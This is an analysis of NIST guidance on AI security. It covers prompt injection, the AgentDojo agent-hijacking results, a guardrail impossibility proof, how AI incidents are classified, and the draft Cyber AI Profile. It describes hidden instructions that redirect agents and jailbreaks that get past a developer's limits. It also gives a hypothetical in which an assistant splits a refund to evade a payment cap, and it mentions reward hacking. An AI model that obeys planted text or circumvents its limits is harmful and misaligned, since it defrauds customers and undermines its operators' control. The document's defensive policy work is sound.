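An attacker can sometimes learn things a model's owner meant to keep private just by sending the model questions. In a membership inference attack, the attacker works out whether a particular record was in the training data, often because models tend to give more confident predictions on records they trained on. If the data came from a clinic for one disease, membership alone reveals a diagnosis. Other attacks recover the content of training records or general facts about the people in them. Encrypting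 the data during training doesn't prevent these attacks, because the information leaks through the finished model's answers.

In model extraction, an attacker uses a model's answers to learn about its weights or design, which may help in building an imitation or preparing an evasion attack. Ordinary security measures apply to the theft of a weights file from a server, but extraction can happen through the same interface that paying customers use.

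Differential privacy, the best-developed protection for training data, adds random noise during training so that no single record has much effect on the result. A number, *ε*, limits that effect. In the strictest version, the model's answers can raise an attacker's odds that a given record was in the data by a factor of at most *e*^*ε*. An attacker who starts out 50% sure can become at most about 52.5% sure if *ε* is 0.1, but up to about 95% sure if *ε* is 3. A smaller *ε* requires more noise, which can make the model less accurate.

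Differential privacy protects individual records, not the model, so it does little to prevent model extraction. The model's owner can limit how many questions each customer asks and look for suspicious patterns, but a patient attacker with several accounts can get around both.

### Prompt injection and misuse

Prompt injection requires the least skill, because the attacker can write it in ordinary language. In a direct attack, the person typing to the model is the attacker. In an indirect one, the attacker puts instructions in an email, a web page or other text that the model will read while working for somebody else. This attacker doesn't need an account on the system, only a good guess about what the model reads. Vassilev and colleagues list indirect prompt injection under availability, integrity and privacy. For example, a hidden sentence could make the refund assistant loop until it stopped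 serving customers, refund the wrong account, or email one customer's address to another.

The espionage campaign run through Claude left open whether a developer's limits on a model are part of the system that needs protecting. In its treatment of misuse, NIST's taxonomy (Vassilev et al.) counts them as part of that system and classifies attempts to get around them as a kind of adversarial machine learning. The appliance company might not care if a customer talked its assistant into writing a rude poem, but a developer whose model can write working malware has to care when users get around its limits.

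Organisations already use several mitigations, according to NIST's notice in the Federal Register. Some are access limits from ordinary security, such as least privilege and "zero trust", which means checking every request even when it comes from inside the network. Others are new, such as an instruction hierarchy, in which the developer trains the model to rank the operator's instructions above the user's, and both above anything in a document. Developers also filter inputs and outputs and train models to refuse harmful requests. All of these except the access limits depend on a model correctly judging text that the attacker chooses.

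The same notice cites tests in which staff at NIST's AI centre hijacked agents. In January 2025, when it was still the US AI Safety Institute, the centre published results for an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's leading models. The researchers used AgentDojo, an open-source test that gives an agent routine jobs in simulated offices, banks and travel services, and plants hostile instructions in the data it reads. An attack succeeds if the agent carries out the planted task. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, but after testers wrote new attacks for this agent, the best succeeded 81% of the time.

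The centre also found that, averaged over five planted tasks, the attacker's success rate rose from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25. If every task had been equally vulnerable, 25 attempts would have brought the rate close to 100%, so the agent evidently resisted some tasks much better than others.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet is more than two years old, so the percentages are a poor guide to current models. The gap between 11% and 81% is more durable evidence, and it shows that a company testing this agent only with known attacks would have underestimated its exposure about sevenfold. Later research on defences is consistent with this. Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026), a digest of substantive comments on agent security from more than 80 organisations and individuals, includes the finding that adaptive attacks beat published defences more than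 90% of the time.

### What the November 2026 draft adds

NIST released a draft successor, SP 2400-102e2026, on 9 November 2026. Hamin (2026) and four co-authors, all of whom worked on the 2025 edition, kept its title, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, and its way of classifying attacks by learning method, stage, goal, access and knowledge. The draft now uses the term "SI", in line with the September order.

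The main change in the draft is that it gives more attention to agents. The 2025 edition had about 60 pages of main text, with roughly eight on evasion and less than one on the security of agents. In a bulletin announcing the draft, NIST (2026) described it as focused on attacks on agentic systems and ways to mitigate them. The draft adds an index of attacks on agents alongside the general one.

Test reports and lists of controls depend on the index because it gives each attack an identifier they can refer to. The 2025 index uses the same identifier for indirect prompt injection, NISTAML.015, whether the hidden sentence produces a rude reply or a stolen refund. Anyone deciding what an agent may do needs to tell those outcomes apart, and a separate index would allow NIST to distinguish them. NIST is taking comments until 18 December 2026, so the categories may still change.

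### Whether prompt injection can be fixed

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre argued in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully fixed. Its blog post, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, bases this argument on a comparison with SQL injection, an older, similar problem.

Programs send commands to databases in a language called SQL. Many early websites built those commands by pasting in whatever a visitor typed, so a visitor could type SQL instead of a name and the database would run it. Parameterised queries prevent this attack, which is called SQL injection. The program first sends the command with gaps in it, then separately sends the visitor's text to fill them, and the database never treats that text as a command. SQL injection still happens on sites whose programmers don't use parameterised queries.

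A language model has no equivalent of the placeholders that separate data from commands in a parameterized SQL query. It predicts each token from all the tokens before it, and it distinguishes instructions from documents only through learned patterns. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre therefore warned developers not to assume that the remedy for SQL injection would work for prompt injection. It advised them to reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks, and to consider not using a language model where the remaining risk is unacceptable.

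*Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2026), a NIST paper published in May 2026, proves that some prompt can get past any finite set of guardrails, the rules and filters that developers put around a model to block harmful output. Help Net Security explains the result in *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt*. The proof extends the reasoning Kurt Gödel used in 1931 to show that finitely many rules cannot settle every question in mathematics. If a developer adds a rule to block the prompt that got through, the guardrails are still a finite set, so some other prompt can get past them.

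The theorem proves only that such a prompt exists, however, and finding it may still be very hard. If finding it costs more than a kettle is worth, the guardrail is good enough for the appliance company, though it might not be for a bank. NIST took the proof as a reason to replace "one and done" security with continuous monitoring and updates to defences. This is sensible, but defences are usually updated after somebody notices an attack, so the updates don't help the first victims.

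Better training can lower the success rate of attacks, but it may not make the problem small enough to live with, as some developers hope, because an attacker can send as many emails as they like. If each email has a 1% chance of fooling the assistant and the chances are independent, 100 emails give the attacker a 63% chance of at least one success. A 1% error rate would be excellent if the errors were only accidents, such as misreading a return date, but it is poor when someone is trying to steal through the assistant.

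Another defence is to separate instructions from data outside the model. The Federal Register notice mentions "agent design patterns with trusted models". In one version, a model that sees only the user's request decides which actions to take, while a second model, with no tools, reads the untrusted email and returns only the facts needed, such as an order number. A hidden instruction in the email may corrupt the order number but can't add a new action to the plan. This comes closer to a parameterised query than training the model does. It also makes the agent less useful, because the agent can't change its plan based on what it reads and so can't handle a request like "do whatever the supplier's email asks".

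Several of those who wrote to NIST went further and argued that limits on what a misled agent can do have to be enforced by software outside the model. A prompt can lead the assistant to request a $5,000 refund, but it can't alter a payment system that rejects anything above $100 without a person's approval. The theorem about guardrails doesn't apply to that kind of limit. The payment system still can't distinguish a $40 refund owed to a customer from one the assistant requested because of a sentence hidden in an email.

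## When a malfunction is a security failure

When the refund assistant pays $40 to a customer who wasn't owed it, the company's accounts look the same whatever the cause. A fraudster may have hidden an instruction in an email, or the assistant may have misread the date on a receipt. The company has to find out which, because a fraudster will probably come back with a larger request.

### Security, safety, reliability and misuse

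NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of the AI Risk Management Framework, defines three of these four terms. A reliable system performs as required, without failure, for a given time under given conditions. Under defined conditions, a safe system does not endanger human life, health, property or the environment. A secure system maintains its confidentiality, integrity and availability through mechanisms that prevent unauthorised access and use. The chapter mentions misuse but does not define it, so here it means deliberately using a system to do harm, as when a customer gets the assistant to draft scam emails.

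The terms overlap because safety concerns the consequences of a bad result, while the other three concern its cause. To classify a case, the company can first ask whether someone caused the result on purpose. If someone did so by interfering with the system, it is a security failure, and if they only used the system for a harmful end, it is misuse. If nobody intended the result, it is a reliability problem. Whatever the cause, it is also a safety failure if it put anyone in danger. For example, if the assistant mistakenly tells a customer that a kettle with a frayed cord is fine to use, it has failed on reliability and safety. If it gave the same answer because an intruder had rewritten the safety page it reads, that would be a failure of security and safety.

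The framework lists seven traits of trustworthy AI. Security, which NIST pairs with resilience, is one of them. An AI system should also be safe, give valid and reliable results, protect privacy, treat people fairly, be open enough that someone can be held accountable for it, and produce outputs that people can explain and interpret. Resilience is the ability to return to normal after an unexpected adverse event, and NIST counts it as part of security. Security has no priority over the other traits, and if any trait does, it is "valid and reliable", which NIST calls a necessary condition of trustworthiness. NIST considers secure but inaccurate systems undesirable. It also warns that improving one trait can damage another. For example, some privacy techniques make a model less accurate when data is scarce. NIST is revising the framework, so the list may change.

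### How NIST divides AI incidents

*Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) is the current edition of SP 800-61, NIST's guide to handling security incidents. It covers only cybersecurity events, not other mishaps such as power failures, and takes its definition of an incident from the Federal Information Security Modernization Act. Under the Act, an incident is an occurrence that jeopardises any of the three security properties without lawful authority, or a violation, or imminent threat of a violation, of law, security policies or acceptable use policies.

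The AI Action Plan told NIST to help bring AI into incident-response standards, and NIST held a workshop on the subject with more than 400 participants on 14 May 2026. NIST Internal Report (IR) 8621, published in early November, summarises the workshop and NIST's next steps. The agency plans to update SP 800-61 and is considering a Part A on cybersecurity incidents involving AI systems, according to MeriTalk. A possible Part B would cover misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions that may cause harm. NIST has set no deadlines for either part.

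The two parts follow a division that NIST staff had proposed at the workshop. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) separated incidents in which AI is attacked from those in which it causes harm. Attacks on AI include prompt injection, model theft, data poisoning and compromised suppliers. "AI-induced" incidents involve harm from the use or failure of AI without a compromise of its security. Examples include a model that helps someone make a bioweapon, confident false statements ("hallucinations") and reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing the intended task.

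One reason to draw the line there is that Part A fits the guide's existing legal definition and readers. Nelson (2026), in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, described those readers as every organisation's incident-response teams, whose job is cybersecurity. Nelson's slides exclude AI that writes more convincing phishing emails from the working definition of an attack on AI. Part A therefore falls mainly under Secure in NIST's Cyber AI Profile. A company whose clerk falls for a phishing email can already use the current guide, whether a person or an AI wrote the email.

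The two kinds of incident also need different responses. A team has to shut out an attacker who may change tactics, but a malfunction requires repairing a system that isn't trying to evade the team.

Part B is also much harder to limit. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) compared the cybersecurity definition with a broader one, under which an AI incident is any event where the development, use or malfunction of AI leads "directly or indirectly" to harm to people, property or the environment. Read literally, the broader definition could include the assistant wrongly refusing a refund. Raunak and Cihon suggested that NIST might limit the harms to something like national security and public safety.

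### What evidence a responder needs

Responders often start with only a bad result. To trace its cause, they need records that many organisations don't keep and can't create afterwards. *Incident Response Preparation for AI Systems* (Saul, 2026) lists the records that Amazon Web Services customers tend to lack when they call its incident-response team.

| Record | What it can help establish |
|---|---|
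| Prompts and outputs | Whether the model read hostile text before it misbehaved |
| History of model versions | Whether the trouble began with an update |
| Access to training data | Who added or changed the examples |
| Traces of an agent's decisions | Where the agent left its task, and what it had just read |
| Drift metrics, which track changes in inputs or performance | Whether the inputs changed before the results did |

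Ordinary security monitoring can miss attacks on an AI assistant. If a hidden sentence leads the assistant to issue a refund, the login records look normal because the assistant used its own account and a tool it is allowed to use. According to ExecutiveGov, workshop participants told NIST that network and identity monitoring can miss prompt injection and changes in a model's behaviour. They also said that a model may respond differently under similar conditions, so investigators can't always reproduce an incident.

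The appliance company rents its model, so the developer probably holds some of the records, such as the version history. ExecutiveGov reported that participants wanted contracts to cover audit rights, incident notices and the supply of evidence. Keeping every record also has a drawback, because the prompts that would help an investigator contain customers' addresses and complaints.

Even with good records, it can be hard to infer the cause of a malfunction from a system's behaviour. Turri (2026) noted in *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice* that a fault can enter when an organisation updates its data, retrains its model or responds to an earlier incident.

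### Five cases

Suppose the image model that judges damage from customers' photographs is right 95% of the time in January and 80% in June. The drop would be a reliability problem if the company had started selling a matte black kettle on which dents are hard to see. It would be poisoning, which belongs in Part A, if someone had slipped mislabelled photographs into the retraining data. If accuracy fell while the model stayed the same, changed inputs are the likelier cause, although a hidden trigger that fraudsters had just started using could look similar. If it fell straight after retraining, the company should check who supplied the new photographs.

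The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Restoring the January model would remove the poison, but it wouldn't help with the matte kettle, which wasn't in that model's training data either. The records may not show whether this was an attack, since a careless employee and a saboteur can mislabel the same photographs.

A confident false answer is easier to classify. If the assistant tells a customer that a two-year warranty lasts five years, that is a mistake and not an attack, like an invented returns policy. Raunak and Cihon put hallucinations under malfunction, which would make this a Part B case. But if NIST limits Part B to national security and public safety, the warranty answer will fall under neither part. The company would still need the prompt log to rule out an attack, because an intruder could have changed the warranty page that the assistant read.

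The jailbreak is the most disputed of the five. A paying chatbot customer words a request so that the model ignores its developer's limits and writes malware. The customer has a valid account, steals nothing and doesn't interrupt the service. Under the statutory definition, breaking an acceptable use policy can be enough to make this an incident. But Raunak and Cihon's working definition of an attack on AI, which comes from a CISA playbook, mentions only the three security properties. Their examples of misuse include a state actor that runs cyber operations through several accounts with an AI provider, much like the campaign Anthropic found on Claude. NIST's taxonomy of adversarial machine learning, by contrast, treats getting around a developer's limits as a type of attack.

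In *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*, McGregor (2026), who runs the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, proposed to the workshop that a security incident occurs when a hosted model serves a request it isn't supposed to. The rule is workable because a responder can check whether a limit existed and whether the user got past it, but can rarely see what the user intended. Its weakness is that a developer who sets no limits can't have this kind of security incident, so a model that helps anyone write malware would have a cleaner security record than one that usually refuses. Classifying such cases as misuse, with their own guidance, would prevent that.

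Now suppose the company uses an agent to compare suppliers' prices, and one supplier's web page contains hidden text telling AI agents to place an order immediately. If the agent does so, the company has suffered an indirect prompt injection, which belongs in Part A even though the agent used only the access it already had. Investigators need a copy of the page as the agent read it, because the supplier can delete the text afterwards. If the page had instead shown an out-of-date price, the agent might have made an equally bad purchase, but that would be a reliability failure.

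In the last case, the agent exceeds its task on its own. The company asks the refund assistant to settle a $160 complaint. The payment system limits single refunds to $100, so the assistant issues two of $80. With no attacker, this is a malfunction and a Part B case. But the assistant also broke a company rule, and the statutory definition includes violations of security policies, so the security team may still have to deal with it. Separate voluntary federal guidance from October 2026 treats the AI system as the source of such an incident, not its target, as National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains.

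The owner and the victim can also classify the same event differently. If the assistant had broken into a supplier's server to finish its task, the supplier would have an ordinary cybersecurity incident. The owner could show that the assistant acted unprompted only with a complete record of what it had read, because a missing email could have contained an instruction.

### How wide the remit should be

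The narrow remit has the advantage of being testable. A tester can try to inject instructions or extract training data and count the successes. Testers can also measure accuracy, but it is often impossible to tell whether a wrong answer indirectly harmed someone.

A narrow remit is also easier to defend politically. When the Commerce Department removed "Safety" from the name of NIST's AI centre in 2025, the centre's security work continued. McGregor gave a commercial reason for the difference, saying that companies cooperate on security because it makes their products more secure, but a catalogue of their accidents can also become evidence in product liability claims. McGregor added that governments have their own reasons to collect accident data because they are large users of AI.

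The objection is that most of what goes wrong for users may have nothing to do with attackers. Craig Porter, an analyst at the consultancy Gartner, predicted that at least 80% of unauthorised AI transactions will come from internal policy violations or misguided AI behaviour, according to TechTarget's *It's time to update incident response for the AI era*. This is weak evidence for the size of the gap because it is a forecast, counts transactions rather than harm, and includes employees who share too much information, which a security team would normally handle. Still, the customer with the frayed cord is in the same danger whether or not an intruder changed the safety page.

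Other fields don't sort their incidents so early. Turri noted that aviation's incident reports cover everything from loading to disembarkation and can be made confidentially, and suggested a mandatory federal repository for AI incidents. A bill that Senator Edward Markey introduced in September 2026 would create a five-member board, without regulatory powers, to investigate major cybersecurity incidents and emerging risks from AI.

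There is a strong case for defining security narrowly, because otherwise "AI security" would come to cover anything that goes wrong with AI. But this is a weaker argument for publishing Part A alone, since a responder usually doesn't know at the start whether there is an attacker and needs the same logs either way. A team with instructions only for attacks might rule out an attack and close the case while the assistant went on promising five-year warranties. NIST could avoid this by giving both parts the same opening steps for preserving evidence and limiting damage. Restricting Part B to national security and public safety would make it easier to write, but it would leave the appliance company without guidance on the failures it is likely to see most often.

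## Outcomes: how NIST is writing the Cyber AI Profile

The incident guidance that NIST is planning would help the appliance company after its assistant had paid the wrong person. NIST's draft Cyber AI Profile, Internal Report (IR) 8596, covers the company's other security work too, from assigning responsibility to restoring backups. It divides the subject into Secure (protecting AI), Defend (using AI for defense) and Thwart (resisting attacks that use AI). A profile adapts the Cybersecurity Framework (CSF) to one setting or technology, and NIST has already produced others for manufacturing, finance and telecommunications.

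### Stating a result and leaving the method open

One CSF outcome is "Identities and credentials for authorized users, services, and hardware are managed by the organization." Credentials are proof of identity, such as passwords or digital keys, but the outcome doesn't specify these or any product. A hardware shop with four employees could achieve it with a list of accounts that the owner checks every few months, while a bank would need specialised software and a team to run it.

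Guidance that prescribes a method goes out of date when the method does. Security departments used to make staff change their passwords every few months, and NIST's digital identity guidelines now prohibit this requirement. The outcome about managing credentials did not need rewording when that changed. But the outcome is vague enough that the shop and the bank can both claim to have achieved it, and so can a company that manages its credentials badly. To fail that company, an assessor needs something more specific to check, which controls provide.

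The CSF has 106 of these outcomes, which NIST calls subcategories, across its six functions. Each has a code, such as PR.AA-01 for the one about credentials. PR stands for Protect, and AA for the group on identity, authentication and access control.

In the Cyber AI Profile, Megas and colleagues repeat all 106 and attach four kinds of material to them:

- general considerations, which apply to more than one of the three focus areas;
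- sample considerations for each area, with some opportunities to use AI listed under Defend;
- references to published standards, guidelines and research;
- a proposed priority from 1 (high) to 3 ("foundational") for each area.

The Cyber AI Profile contains 318 priority ratings and more than 70 pages of tables. It assumes that the reader already has a cybersecurity programme, so it aims to cover only what AI adds.

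The references are uneven. Under Thwart, many entries have only a note that AI-specific references are "pending additional inputs". The lists of SP 800-53 controls come unaltered from an existing NIST table that matches controls to CSF outcomes, so the 14 controls listed for PR.AA-01, for example, were not selected with AI in mind. NIST is adapting the controls to AI in a separate project, the control overlays.

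### PR.AA-01 and the refund assistant

The general advice for PR.AA-01 is to give AI systems unique, traceable identities and credentials, so that an organisation can track what they do. More specific advice differs across the three focus areas.

| Focus area | Proposed priority | Advice in the preliminary draft |
|---|---|---|
| Secure | 1 | AI systems may need their own accounts, and organisations need to be able to trace actions back to the system that took them |
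| Defend | 2 | Give defensive AI agents unique, traceable identities; use AI to spot unusual logins that older rules might miss |
| Thwart | 1 | Standard practices apply; the priority is high because AI makes it easier for attackers to get hold of credentials |

Suppose the refund assistant logs in to the payment system with an account that the whole customer service team shares. When somebody notices a strange refund, the log shows only that "support" issued it, so the company can't tell whether a person or the assistant did. Following the Secure column, the company would give the assistant its own account and its own digital key, and record that account against every refund it makes. An investigator could then quickly list all of the assistant's refunds, and the company could switch the assistant off without locking out its staff.

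A separate account wouldn't stop a prompt injection, because a misled assistant would still log in with its own account. A different outcome, PR.AA-05, covers limits on what the account can do and is also rated 1 for Secure.

The row leaves the company to decide how unique an identity has to be. If the assistant is talking to 50 customers at once through one account, the log will show that the assistant paid a refund but not which conversation led to it. A company that only created the account would have followed the first half of the advice but failed at the second. It would also need to record a conversation number. An outcome-based document can reasonably leave that detail to the reader, though one more sentence would have prevented the mistake.

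Some advice that the company needs is also in the wrong column. Under PR.AA-03, which concerns authenticating users, services and hardware, the Defend column recommends giving every AI agent its own identity and protecting that identity as carefully as a privileged user's account. The Secure column for the same outcome has only the statement that standard cybersecurity practices apply. The refund assistant is an agent with access to money, so the Defend advice applies to it, but somebody reading only the Secure column would miss it. The draft's advice on prompt injection is misplaced in the same way.

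### Rows where AI changes nothing

The stock phrase is right for some outcomes, such as PR.DS-02, which calls for protecting data in transit between systems. All three focus areas have a priority of 3 and a statement that standard practices apply. When the company's software sends a customer's message to the rented model, it should encrypt the connection, just as it would for a card payment. The general column lists some dangers specific to AI, including data poisoning, but the remedy for data in transit is still the usual encryption.

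PR.DS-01, on stored data, also has the phrase "standard cybersecurity practices apply" under Secure, but its priority is 1. Megas and colleagues explain that stored data is critical to many AI systems because a model trained on corrupted data won't work well, while the safeguards (encryption and backups) are the same as for other software. The appliance company, for example, urgently needs to protect the file of support conversations it uses to adapt its model, but it can do so with ordinary methods. An outcome can therefore be urgent without requiring new safeguards, which matters for the argument over priorities.

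### From concept paper to preliminary draft

NIST began with a concept paper in February 2025 and took comments until 14 March. The paper proposed a CSF profile covering three "sources of risk". NIST's *Event Registration* notice for the first workshop lists them as the cybersecurity of AI systems, AI-enabled attacks and AI-enabled defence.

Most early advice was to build on what existed. Slides from the April workshop (NIST (2025)) include requests to extend existing frameworks to AI and the comment "Don't re-invent wheel". The Cybersecurity Coalition, an industry group, argued that AI brings new challenges but doesn't in itself require fundamental changes to how organisations handle security, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *AI Profile for NIST CSF Would Help Risk Management Pros*. Respondents disagreed on how much to merge, and some wanted NIST to incorporate the AI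 Risk Management Framework as well.

NIST held the workshop on 3 April 2025, online and at its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence, which runs the project. By December, NIST had kept the CSF as the base but turned the three sources of risk into three focus areas, and it was treating AI-enabled defence as a set of opportunities as well as a risk.

In August and September, NIST held three online working sessions, one for each focus area, to find out which outcomes mattered most. Anyone could register, and NIST's *There’s Still Time to Register! NCCoE Cyber AI Profile Virtual Working Sessions* gave a limit of 500 participants per session. These sessions strongly influenced the priorities in the draft.

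Two people from NIST and seven from MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the federal government, wrote the preliminary draft, which was published on 16 December 2025. NIST said that more than 6,500 people in its "community of interest" had contributed, according to ClearanceJobs' *NIST Releases New AI Cybersecurity Framework and It's Just the Beginning* (2025). People can join that community by email or sign-up form, so the number who gave input was probably much smaller.

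### What reviewers asked for

The public had 45 days to comment, until 30 January 2026. The second workshop took place during the comment period, on 14 January, and drew people from government, industry and universities. According to NIST's account, participants supported the project and wanted worked examples and detailed help with implementation, especially for smaller organisations. They also asked NIST to avoid guidance so specific that new technology would soon make it useless, a request that is hard to reconcile with the first.

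Two groups run by the Center for Cybersecurity Policy also sent written comments, which the Center summarises in *Cybersecurity Coalition, Hacking Policy Council Comment on NIST Cyber AI Profile*. The Cybersecurity Coalition wanted a clearer explanation of how NIST's frameworks fit together. It also said the draft doesn't deal with the demands autonomous agents will place on identity management, particularly when no human is supervising. This criticism is a little harsh given PR.AA-01, but that row doesn't cover agents dealing with other agents.

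The Hacking Policy Council, which represents companies interested in security research, asked NIST to separate security risks from broader problems such as bias and hallucinations, because organisations find, fix and disclose them in different ways. The draft covers only cybersecurity, yet its staff training advice under Defend includes teaching analysts to spot hallucinations and bias. Some overlap is unavoidable, because an analyst who acts on a hallucinated alert has a security problem, but the Council is right that the draft should specify which kind of failure it means.

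NIST held three more public online sessions in the spring. The first, on 28 April, covered the priorities and the phrase "standard cybersecurity practices apply". The second, on 5 May, was about AI agents and zero trust, and the third, on 12 May, was about the needs of different readers.

The April session shows how NIST uses comments. Staff had grouped the complaints into themes, turned them into numbered options and marked one option as NIST's preference. Participants then discussed the options and answered questions in an anonymous online poll, and NIST took further comments until 15 May. NIST does not have to follow the majority view. Marking a preference before the poll may also have influenced the answers, although it showed participants what they were arguing against.

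### Whether to rank the outcomes

The preliminary draft calls the outcomes it rates 3 "foundational", meaning generally important but less urgent than the rest. The term is unfortunate because it usually suggests work that should come first.

NIST's *Cyber AI Profile COI Working Sessions* (2026), the slides from the April session, lists five main complaints from reviewers about the ratings. Reviewers wanted clearer definitions and an explanation of the rating method, better names for the levels, sharper boundaries between them, an additional level, and an explanation of why one outcome could have different ratings in different focus areas. None of these was a request to remove priorities, but NIST included removal among four options and marked it as its preferred one.

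| Option | What would change | Secure rating for PR.AA-01 in NIST's sample |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Keep the three levels | NIST would refine the levels and their definitions | 1 |
| 2. Add a fourth level | The new level would mark activities to address first | 4 |
| 3. Replace the scale | Ratings would show how far the AI advice departs from traditional cybersecurity | Minimal |
| 4. Remove the ratings | The advice, reasons and references would stay | None |

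The sample ratings look like placeholders. In the third option's sample, for instance, the Thwart column is rated "Substantial" although its text still states that standard practices apply.

That third option would be a mistake even with the right labels, because it measures novelty, which is a bad guide to what to do first. Under PR.DS-01, for example, protecting the file of support conversations needs only ordinary encryption and backups, so it would get the lowest rating on the new scale, and a busy manager working down from the top would reach it last.

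NIST gave six reasons for removing the ratings. Without them, the profile would suit more kinds of organisation, work better alongside other CSF profiles and stay useful for longer, since AI changes quickly and priorities would become outdated. It would also emphasise what is specific to AI. Readers could set their own priorities from the advice and the reasons given for it. Finally, removing the ratings would end confusion in the Defend column, where a rating might refer to the opportunity to use AI, the precautions for using it, or both.

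The last of these reveals a real defect. GV.OC-03, on legal and contractual requirements, is rated 1 under Defend. The entry suggests using AI to summarise regulations and warns that defensive AI tools must handle logs in line with privacy law, so a reader can't tell whether the urgent part is using AI or restricting it. The defect affects only Defend, so NIST could drop the ratings there, or give each entry two, and leave Secure and Thwart unchanged.

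The concern about other profiles is reasonable too, because a bank that also uses NIST's financial profile could end up with two conflicting rankings. But NIST has set priorities in a profile before. *Cybersecurity Framework Smart Grid Profile* (Marron, Gopstein and colleagues, 2019) prioritizes the subcategories for the electricity industry. The preliminary draft also explains that community profiles apply the CSF "to prioritize cybersecurity outcomes in a specific context". Without priorities, the new profile would be a useful commentary on the CSF, but it would not serve that purpose.

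The claim that readers can work out priorities for themselves can be tested on a small example. One person at the appliance company might look after both security and the printers, and want to know what to do first about the refund assistant. The draft has 12 outcomes on access control, training and data security. Under Secure, it rates five of them 1, two of them 2 and five of them 3. Without the numbers, this person could still pick out the six outcomes that have AI-specific advice in the Secure column. Those six include every outcome rated 1 or 2 except PR.DS-01, which covers stored data and is rated 1.

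That result supports NIST's argument more than one might expect, but the method has two drawbacks. First, the person has to read the tables, 70-odd pages if the exercise covers every outcome, and ends up with an unranked list. Second, the method misses PR.DS-01, the outcome most relevant to poisoning, which is a serious risk for a company that trains its assistant on messages from strangers. NIST would keep the written reasons for urgency, which would help a careful reader notice PR.DS-01. The draft's rules require those reasons for anything rated 1 or 2, so they would still hint at some of the old ratings.

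Small organisations have a different reason to distrust the current ratings. Under Secure, PR.AA-03 (authentication) has a 3 and PR.AA-01 has a 1. Suppose the appliance company's staff all share one password. If the company followed the ratings, it would create a separate account for its assistant before giving its employees proper logins, which is the wrong order. The ratings make sense only for an organisation that has already dealt with the basics, as Megas and colleagues assume, and small companies are the least likely to have done so.

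Adding another level, as some reviewers asked, would be better than removing the numbers. Removing them would end this particular error, but the company still wouldn't know where to start. With another level, NIST could mark a small set of outcomes as prerequisites, such as proper logins and working backups, and the company would know what to do before addressing AI. The remaining ratings could keep their present meaning. They would still be subjective, and NIST would have to revise them occasionally, but it would have to revise its advice about AI just as often.

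It is also strange that NIST held three public sessions in the summer of 2025 to gather priorities but, by the following April, preferred not to publish any. The change meets the January request for guidance that won't become outdated, but it does much less for the security chiefs who had told NIST they needed help deciding what to do first.

### What "standard cybersecurity practices apply" means

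The phrase appears in well over a hundred places in the draft. Reviewers found it ambiguous because organisations may already have their own definition of standard practice, or one supplied by a regulator. The draft uses it to mean both that NIST identified no considerations unique to the focus area and that the organisation's existing cybersecurity activities are sufficient for AI systems.

The first part reports what NIST found, but the second is a promise about another company that doesn't follow from it, because NIST may have missed something or the company's security may be poor. In PR.AA-03, for example, the draft's Defend column gives advice for AI agents that the Secure column implies is unnecessary.

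NIST offered two new definitions in April. Under the first, organisations "should still ensure" that the applicable safeguards cover their AI components, the connections between them and the channels through which they act. The second keeps the statement that existing activities are sufficient but adds "within the context of acceptable risk". NIST preferred the second, and also preferred to replace the phrase being defined with a statement that it had identified no AI-specific considerations.

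The new wording is better because it describes the limits of NIST's search. The preferred definition weakens that improvement by keeping the promise in the word "sufficient." Someone at the appliance company could read that word and never check whether the encryption on the customer database also covers the copy of the data used to train the assistant. The other definition is wordier, but it would prompt that person to check.

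### Where the draft stands

When NIST released the preliminary draft, it planned to publish an initial public draft in 2026. On 3 August, it published reports on both workshops. *Workshop Summary Report for “Cyber AI Profile” Hybrid Workshop #1* (Megas, Patrick and Snyder, 2026) came out 16 months after the workshop. The initial public draft had still not appeared by early December.

An organisation that wants to use the Cyber AI Profile today therefore has to use the December 2025 version, which includes the ratings NIST would prefer to drop and a warning that significant changes are possible. Under the September order, the next version will presumably have "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in its title. NIST's April roadmap shows a third public workshop and, with a question mark, a second public draft before the final version, so the profile is unlikely to be finished until well into 2027.

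## Controls: adapting existing federal safeguards to AI

To check whether the appliance company "manages" its assistant's credentials, an assessor must first decide what good management looks like. A control leaves less for the assessor to decide because it states something the company must do.

Participants in the first workshop on the Cyber AI Profile valued the Cybersecurity Framework but also wanted implementation guidance "looking at security controls", according to Katerina Megas, who co-wrote the profile and was quoted by MeriTalk. In August 2025 NIST published a concept paper proposing to adapt SP 800-53, its catalogue of controls, to AI.

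### The parts of a control

SP 800-53 sorts its controls into 20 families, each with a two-letter code, such as AC for access control and CM for configuration management. For example, AU-04, from the audit family, requires an organisation to set aside enough storage for its audit records (the logs of who did what) to meet its retention requirements. Those requirements are a parameter, which each organisation sets for itself. A hospital might choose six years and a hardware shop 90 days.

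A discussion below the control statement explains the control's purpose and gives advice. AU-04 also has an enhancement, AU-04(1), which requires moving the records to a different system at intervals the organisation chooses. Anyone who selects an enhancement must also implement the base control.

A control's statement counts for more in an assessment than its discussion. According to NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, assessors judge a control against its statement with the blanks filled in, while organisations can use the discussion "as needed". A hospital that wrote "six years" and deleted its logs after one would fail AU-04, but it might well pass if it had only ignored a suggestion in the discussion.

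### Baselines and overlays

No organisation needs every control in the catalogue, so NIST's *Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020) offers three starting sets, for systems of low, moderate and high impact. An agency first rates the harm that would follow from a loss of confidentiality, of integrity and of availability, and the highest of the three ratings determines the system's impact level.

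Suppose a federal laboratory uses a model to predict when its cooling pumps will fail. A stranger who read the pumps' vibration data would do little harm, but false predictions could close the laboratory for a week. The agency might rate confidentiality low, and integrity and availability moderate, which makes the whole system moderate. The agency would start with the moderate baseline and then tailor it, adding controls, dropping those that don't apply and recording its reasons.

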